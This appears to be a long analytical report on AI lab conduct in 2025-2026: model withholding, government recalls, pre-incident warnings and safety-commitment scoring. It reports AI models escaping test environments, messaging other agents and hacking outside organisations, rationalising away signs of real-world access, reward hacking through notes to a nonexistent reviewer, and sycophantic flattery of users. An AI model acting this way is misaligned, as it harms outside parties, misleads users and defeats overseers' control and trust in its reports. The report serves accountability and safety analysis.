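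Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that most worried the company. Anthropic's best-known act of restraint therefore went beyond its own rules, which speaks well of the people who made the decision. But the company could have released the model without breaking those rules, and outsiders could not use them to tell when the restriction should end.

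In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to share the model with about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. Officials seem to have worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also seem to have doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the new customers and the government.

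Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that no law let the White House block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would offer its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders".

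### Released, recalled and restored

On 2 June, the Trump administration issued an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the order asked companies to submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Officials had reportedly considered 90 days until companies lobbied against it. According to the Stimson Center, the order also called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the screening.

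A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its first matching pair of public and restricted models. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 went, without its cybersecurity safeguards, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 went to everyone, but classifiers passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions.

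Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and had not found one. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all customers' traffic with the new models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, so business customers who had relied on it to keep none of their traffic lost some privacy.

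Fable 5 also had a safeguard against distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. It passed requests that looked like distillation to Opus 4.8, and the Stimson Center reports that users at first got no notice when this happened. A researcher comparing models could have recorded Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

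The following day, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

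Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that a general rule of this kind would stop nearly all new releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House. Amazon's cloud business was one of the Glasswing partners.

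The public account of the government's evidence comes largely from Anthropic, which had reason to play it down. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and thought the prompts supported defensive work. Officials may have had another reason for the order. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* cites a report by the news site Semafor that they also worried a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials didn't mention this when they discussed the export controls.

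On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale around the world on 1 July. In the meantime, security teams in allied countries had lost a tool for finding flaws in their systems. The European Union had received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

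OpenAI faced similar pressure before its next launch. In late June, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly at the government's request. The framework was officially voluntary, but OpenAI had already seen the government force a rival to withdraw its best products, which must have made a request harder to refuse.

Labs continued to release their models' most dangerous abilities separately from the rest after the crisis. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model. OpenAI had judged the model's cybersecurity ability "critical", and at first limited its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme in which security professionals apply for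 one of three levels of access, each of which blocks fewer requests than public access does.

### Keeping quiet about cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic published new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another that works against a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without putting anyone in immediate danger.

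In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses affected systems in use, and the companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

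The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Other organisations can follow that advice without knowing what the flaw is, so secrecy harms defenders less than usual here. But they can't tell how urgent the move is. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, a report for the news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable.

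The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two government notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The notices may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a hospital's IT manager would have had trouble deciding what to do from reading both.

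The labs could have reduced this drawback a little by including a hash in their statement, like those Anthropic published in April. It would eventually have let outsiders check what each company knew in December. There may be a good reason they left it out, but the statement doesn't give one. For now, the public has to trust two companies and a few officials about the size of the problem.

### Caution, publicity, computing power or pressure?

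Anthropic's critics and rivals doubt that caution was its real reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Some say it wanted publicity, and others say it lacked the computing power to sell the model widely. Government pressure is a fourth possible reason for holding a model back. Several of these reasons could apply at once, but each leads to different predictions.

A shortage of computing power is the easiest explanation to test. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI gave investors this explanation, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look short of resources. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson denying the shortage: "Compute is not a constraint".

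A shortage of computing power would not explain why Anthropic allowed only cybersecurity work or chose partners that maintain important software. To save computing power, Anthropic could have charged more or limited each customer's use, whatever the work. The June release is even harder to explain this way, because Anthropic sold one of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to everybody and restricted the other, though they were the same model at the same price and differed in their safeguards.

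A capacity shortage does explain some other limits. Anthropic said openly that it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. A shortage may also have made it easier to withhold Mythos Preview in April, since a company gives up less by not selling a model it could barely supply.

Government pressure clearly explains the June suspension and the delay in widening access to Mythos, and it probably explains the limits on GPT-5.6. It poorly explains Anthropic's original decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The company had been talking to officials before the April announcement, but the reported White House objections came later, when it wanted to share the model more widely. In December, the labs and the government agreed on secrecy, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies would have kept quiet without being asked.

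If Anthropic was seeking publicity, we would expect it to have talked a lot about danger, exaggerated it and given up little. It did talk about danger more than its main rival, OpenAI. A *Financial Times* analysis, republished in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that 5 in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's official statements, posts and articles in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI.

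Those figures can't show whether the warnings were sincere. A company would use such words often if it was frightened, but also if it had found that fear helped sales. The count also includes mentions of regulation and restrictions, which may have raised Anthropic's total because it spent much of the year in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use. OpenAI rarely used these words but still restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber and parts of Astra, so a lab can restrict its models without talking much about risk.

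The evidence on exaggeration is mixed. In Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an unnamed industry figure who had access to Project Glasswing said that some of Anthropic's public statements were overblown. He said that Mythos could not hack into critical systems on a simple command and was "just a model" that codes better than earlier ones. EFF, a digital rights group, also argued that Mythos was not uniquely dangerous and that Anthropic had added to public anxiety.

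Anthropic replied that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of the most serious kinds within a month. Mozilla alone fixed 271 problems in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Better coding ability could produce both results, because a model that is good at code is also good at finding mistakes in it. The Firefox count is strong evidence that Anthropic did not make up the ability, though the critic may be right that breaking into a well-defended network takes much more than finding a flaw.

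How much Anthropic gave up is also debatable. It lost about two months of general sales and gave away a lot of computing power, but it gained access to some of the world's largest companies and a reputation for having the most powerful model. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, makes a similar point. It sympathises with people who call such announcements scaremongering as marketing, partly because a public version followed two months later. It also describes Fable as very impressive. If the warnings were mainly advertising, they may have backfired, since critics argue that they helped bring about the June ban.

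Anthropic blocked the dangerous uses in particular, helped defenders first, and opened up as its safeguards improved, as a cautious company would have done. Willison, an independent software developer, found the security risks credible in April and thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. The difference between July's openness and December's secrecy also fits caution better than publicity-seeking, because a company looking for attention would have gained more from giving details of the December discovery.

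The main difficulty for this explanation is the timing of Fable 5's release. By 22 May, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, software makers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. Anthropic released Fable 5 eighteen days later, when many systems must still have been vulnerable. It kept its word, because in April it had promised to wait for better safeguards, not for everyone to repair their software. But the public's safety then depended heavily on classifiers that Anthropic expected somebody to get past eventually.

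Anthropic also wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too many harmless requests. In weighing the harm, the company was probably willing to annoy customers to reduce the risk, but not to delay the release until most of the known flaws were gone.

### Models that outsiders never hear about

A company may already be using a model internally while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public learned that it existed. The company was worried enough about the model damaging its internal systems that it held a 24-hour review before allowing this use, its first such review.

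A model can harm people outside the company even while it is kept internal. During testing in July, OpenAI's models hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. Limits on who can buy a model don't prevent this kind of accident.

Outsiders know even less about models that labs never announce. The December statement confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models capable of important discoveries in mathematics, but it did not name them or describe what else they could do. A lab might also abandon a model because it is dangerous, expensive to run, or no better than the previous one, and the public would see nothing in any of these cases.

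People therefore argue mostly about cases that a company chose to publicise, so publicity will seem to be a common motive for withholding models even if it rarely is. A lab that has told nobody about a dangerous model could also be using it every day.

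## What do internal records show that labs knew before harm occurred?

Public records show what staff at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic knew before several incidents in 2025 and 2026. In nearly all of them, staff had already thought about the issue, but what they knew was often vaguer than later headlines suggested.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what staff had noticed.

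OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

Expert testers talk to each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some warned that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

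The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI chose these results over its testers' doubts and launched the update.

The user trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score better. The trial's results helped persuade OpenAI that there wasn't a problem. OpenAI had also begun rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which it thinks contributed to the sycophancy.

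OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many of them were exposed within a few days.

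OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. Willison (2025) considers overruling the testers' "vibe checks" the biggest mistake. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them or who made the final decision.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

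On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* explains that the document defined acceptable and unacceptable replies for Meta's chatbots and circulated among the people hired to build and train them. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and one acceptable reply described a child's body as "a work of art". Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the rules also allowed false medical information and help with racist arguments.

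Meta's rules for its chatbots had a section on users who describe themselves as children, so its staff had considered what the chatbots might tell children well before journalists asked. In a letter to Meta, US senator Ed Markey cites Reuters' report that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reviewed and approved the rules. Markey also urges Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots, so the company had already received at least one outside warning.

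The document shows what Meta permitted, which may differ from what its chatbots did. It doesn't show how many children had such conversations or how the conversations affected them.

Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the guidelines were authentic and changed the passages allowing such chats after Reuters raised concerns. The company called their inclusion an error. Senator Josh Hawley (2025) objected in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that Meta had retracted the rules only after they became public, and he told the company to preserve its records for Congress.

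"Error" could mean that the reviewers missed the passage, which is possible in a 200-page document, or that they read it and thought it acceptable at the time. Meta's standards distinguished between what a chatbot may do and what is "ideal or even preferable", so staff may have thought they were only marking an outer limit. But the purpose of that section was to decide how far a chatbot may go with a child. The review was careless if the reviewers missed the passage, and their judgement was very poor if they knowingly approved it.

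### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and became his suicide coach.

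OpenAI knew that people asked chatbots about suicide, because its account of the flattering update mentions testing how its models answer such questions. The wider danger was public by the autumn of 2024, when a family filed a similar lawsuit against another chatbot company, Character.AI. But neither fact shows that OpenAI knew what ChatGPT might do over months of conversation with one troubled user. A model could answer a single question about suicide well and still give harmful answers later in a long conversation.

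The families allege that the company knew much more. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises their main accusation as "knowingly releasing" a sycophantic and manipulative chatbot. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, who claims that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and twice changed the Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm.

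If the second claim is accurate, somebody at OpenAI must have thought about the subject and approved new wording. But the staff could have had a humane reason for an instruction to keep talking, since ending the conversation might leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. Their reasons would matter a great deal, and we can't determine them from Edelson's statement.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Booth's *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (2025) reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the system.

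The figure of 100 supports OpenAI's claim that it had taken precautions. It is also evidence that OpenAI foresaw this danger, because the company must have prepared ChatGPT for it. If ChatGPT responded to signs of risk that often, a court may ask why the conversations could continue.

*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI submitted excerpts from Adam's chats under seal with its answer to the lawsuit, so the public can't read them. Even the full chats would mainly show what ChatGPT wrote. Establishing what employees knew would take emails, test results and meeting minutes.

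Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, over three other suicides and the experiences of four other users. Matthew Bergman, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to emotionally entangle users" and released it without the safeguards they needed (Fortune, 2025). Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases so that they could share evidence and legal argument (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' suit among them. By August, when another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, Microsoft was also a defendant (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

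Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Lawyers filed four more private suits on the same day. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs.

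The rulings reported up to early December 2026 concerned how and where these cases will proceed, and did not settle what OpenAI knew or whether ChatGPT caused any death. In an April 2026 ruling that bears on foresight, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death case while the California courts dealt with related ones. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By that reasoning, a memo about suicidal users might do little to help a claim by the family of someone killed by a delusional user.

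### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, though OpenAI had intended neither.

After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. The leaders handling it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They had staff fix the visible faults and rebuild the affected system, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way out, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI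 to investigate, and it announced its involvement two days later.

OpenAI says the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It already had programs that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not run them on these tests. It has since set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

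Anthropic did not know about its incidents when they happened. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found the first three cases, the earliest from April. The test systems had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

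Nobody at Anthropic had warned about the open connection, but the company knew about the model tendencies that made it dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, identifies two of them. The models explained away evidence that they had reached real systems, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, yet it had largely relied on a single protection, the correct setup of the test environment.

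Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it said they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. By the end of August, it blamed both. The later explanation is somewhat more credible because it reflects worse on the company.

Nolan (2026) reports that both companies paused some of their work, Anthropic for several weeks and OpenAI for two weeks. Anthropic describes its pause as partial, covering outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training tasks for unreleased models.

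Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the Commission's AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

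The EU could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or in January if they are delayed, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies could be fined up to 3% of yearly sales, but it isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, an argument that legal experts have questioned. If the experts are right, a lab could face stricter duties for selling a model than for testing the same model with its safeguards switched off.

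### Where the failures lay

A company can fail to foresee a harm, foresee it but give it little weight, or take it seriously but do a poor job of preventing it. Most of these episodes involve more than one of these failures.

| Episode | What staff foresaw | Where the failure seems to lie | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Sycophancy in general, and something "off" in this model | Little weight given to testers' doubts | How clear the testers' warnings were |
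| Meta's rules | Conversations between chatbots and children | Little weight, if reviewers knowingly approved the passage | What Meta means by "error" |
| Self-harm cases | Users asking about suicide | Little weight, according to the families | What employees knew, and whether ChatGPT caused the deaths |
| OpenAI's agents | Unauthorised messages and internet access | Poor prevention, because the warning didn't reach the right people | Why it didn't |
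| Anthropic's agents | The models' tendencies, but not the open connection | Partly lack of foresight, partly poor prevention | How far the tendencies caused the incidents |

Of these cases, the open internet connection at Anthropic comes closest to being a problem that nobody foresaw, but checking the connection before each test would still have been an ordinary precaution.

Saying "the company knew" can be misleading when only some of its employees did. One team at OpenAI had noticed the problem, but the people deciding whether to resume the tests hadn't heard about it, so they couldn't take it into account. Hiring more people to look for harms would not have fixed this, because the failure was in passing the warning on.

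None of these published records shows an executive reading a specific forecast of serious harm and releasing the product anyway. The families suing OpenAI allege something close to that, and the evidence in their cases may support or contradict their claims.

### How hindsight changes a warning

A warning looks clearer once people know what happened next, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. A reader who knows that the April update was sycophantic can easily take "slightly off" to mean "sycophantic", although the testers hadn't made that connection.

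Suppose testers feel vaguely uneasy about 10 of a company's 40 updates, and only two updates turn out badly, both among those 10. Before launch, the testers' unease meant a 20% chance of trouble, so blocking every update they disliked would have stopped eight good updates along with the two bad ones. An investigator who studies only the two failures will miss the eight false alarms, find that testers gave a warning both times, and perhaps conclude that the company ignored an obvious pattern.

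That could still be a sensible policy. Delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a week does little harm compared with sending a harmful version to hundreds of millions of people. So allowing for hindsight makes OpenAI's decision easier to understand but doesn't entirely excuse it. To judge it properly, outsiders would need to know how often testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it has not published what testers thought of each.

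Hindsight can also make prevention look easier than it was. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But for its investigation, OpenAI improved a monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. If the present system benefited from that work, its success against an attack its designers have already studied is unsurprising, and a different attack would be a better test.

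### The warnings that nobody hears about

Cases like these are also a biased sample, because problems that staff fix rarely become public. If staff at one lab find 100 serious problems and fix 95, while staff at another find 10 and fix 5, each lab has five failures, each with a memo proving that somebody knew. From outside, the two labs look equally negligent, although the first fixed 95% of the problems it found and the second only half.

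Harms that did occur can go unrecorded too. If OpenAI had said nothing in July, Anthropic might never have searched its own records. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know it had happened. The absence of Google DeepMind and xAI from these episodes is therefore not evidence that they handle warnings better.

A few warnings that led to changes have become public. In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, staff saw signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version, so the warning changed the model that its partners received in April.

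In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were creating flawed tasks faster than they could check them. During the freeze, it withdrew over 10% of the tasks until they were fixed. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. These sacrifices are good evidence that the company took the problems seriously.

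OpenAI has also acted on a warning by pausing a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions the incident, which happened before the Hugging Face breach.

These precautions did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about bad training tasks as false alarms, and that it had overlooked tests run by outsiders in its security work. It published this history a month after disclosing its models' break-ins, when it had a strong incentive to show that it had been careful.

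Anthropic suspects that the checks on its training tasks prevented worse incidents. Such claims are usually impossible to verify, but the company tried to test this one by training a model on 80 real tasks that its monitors or reviewers had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic also ran the original model and several of its public models through the cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly.

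The experiment suggests that removing flawed tasks prevents some harm. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary training run, because every task in the experiment was flawed, whereas such a run without the checks would have mixed flawed tasks with many sound ones.

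## Do labs keep their published commitments?

Anyone can read a company's public commitments, unlike its staff's private warnings, but outsiders usually depend on the company for evidence that it kept those commitments. Researchers who score companies' commitments therefore measure mostly what the companies have published. The best-documented breaches came out through former employees and journalists.

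### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report the models' limitations. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies.

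Researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The next five after OpenAI were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%.

The commitment to protect weights has three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A lab that does all three but publicly describes only the first would score 1, 0 and 0. If it had also published evidence for 24 of the other 27 indicators, its total would be 25 out of 30. With every indicator counted equally, that is 83.3%, the same as OpenAI's score.

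Suppose a second lab has the same record on everything else, but has never looked for insider threats and lets any engineer copy the weights. It also scores 1, 0 and 0, and ends up with the same 83.3%. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so they can't tell the two labs apart. The first lab could raise its score to 90% by publishing two more documents, without making its weights any safer.

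Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, and that a company may have security reasons not to disclose how it detects insider threats. They still think it fair to judge companies on their disclosures, since the companies made the promises in public and say they favour transparency.

Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. These scores are poor evidence of how well companies guard their models, because some of the 11 mostly don't develop models, and Meta, which also scored zero, was publicly releasing the weights of its main models at the time.

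The method can also make a company look better than it is, because Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, news reports and outside research. Nothing a company kept unpublished could lower its score. One indicator is whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company could earn that point with a published child-safety policy even if its staff worked from internal rules like the ones Reuters found at Meta.

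### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Twenty companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. This promise is unusually easy to check because it only requires seeing whether a document exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies that signed.

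Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that did exist against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

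Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Much of the median company's shortfall therefore consists of things that at least one AI company already promises to do. The nuclear industry had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. But a lab would find it hard to reject the comparison with nuclear power if its own framework is about preventing thousands of deaths.

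These scores rate what companies promise, and a company with a low score may keep every promise it has made. But a broken promise would be hard to detect, because many frameworks say only that a company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", which allows it to do almost anything. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk.

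### How much companies disclose about their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. The biggest labs were in the middle. According to *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

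IBM's lead doesn't mean that it is the most careful developer. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that companies selling to other businesses are considerably more transparent than the rest. Corporate customers may ask more questions before they buy. A company that sells modest models to banks also has less to hide from competitors than one trying to build the most capable model.

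Companies could affect their scores by submitting reports on their own models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that did so, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The index team compiled the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. A company can add facts that an outsider would never find, so a small difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores would mean little. The scored models, which include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, are also old by now.

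This index and the White House study aren't fully independent. Two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both, and the White House study based its method partly on the index's first edition. If that method gives too much credit for paperwork, both sets of scores will have the same flaw.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. A company's score in each of six areas is the average of the experts' grades, and its total score is the average of those six scores.

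| Company | Total | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
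| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
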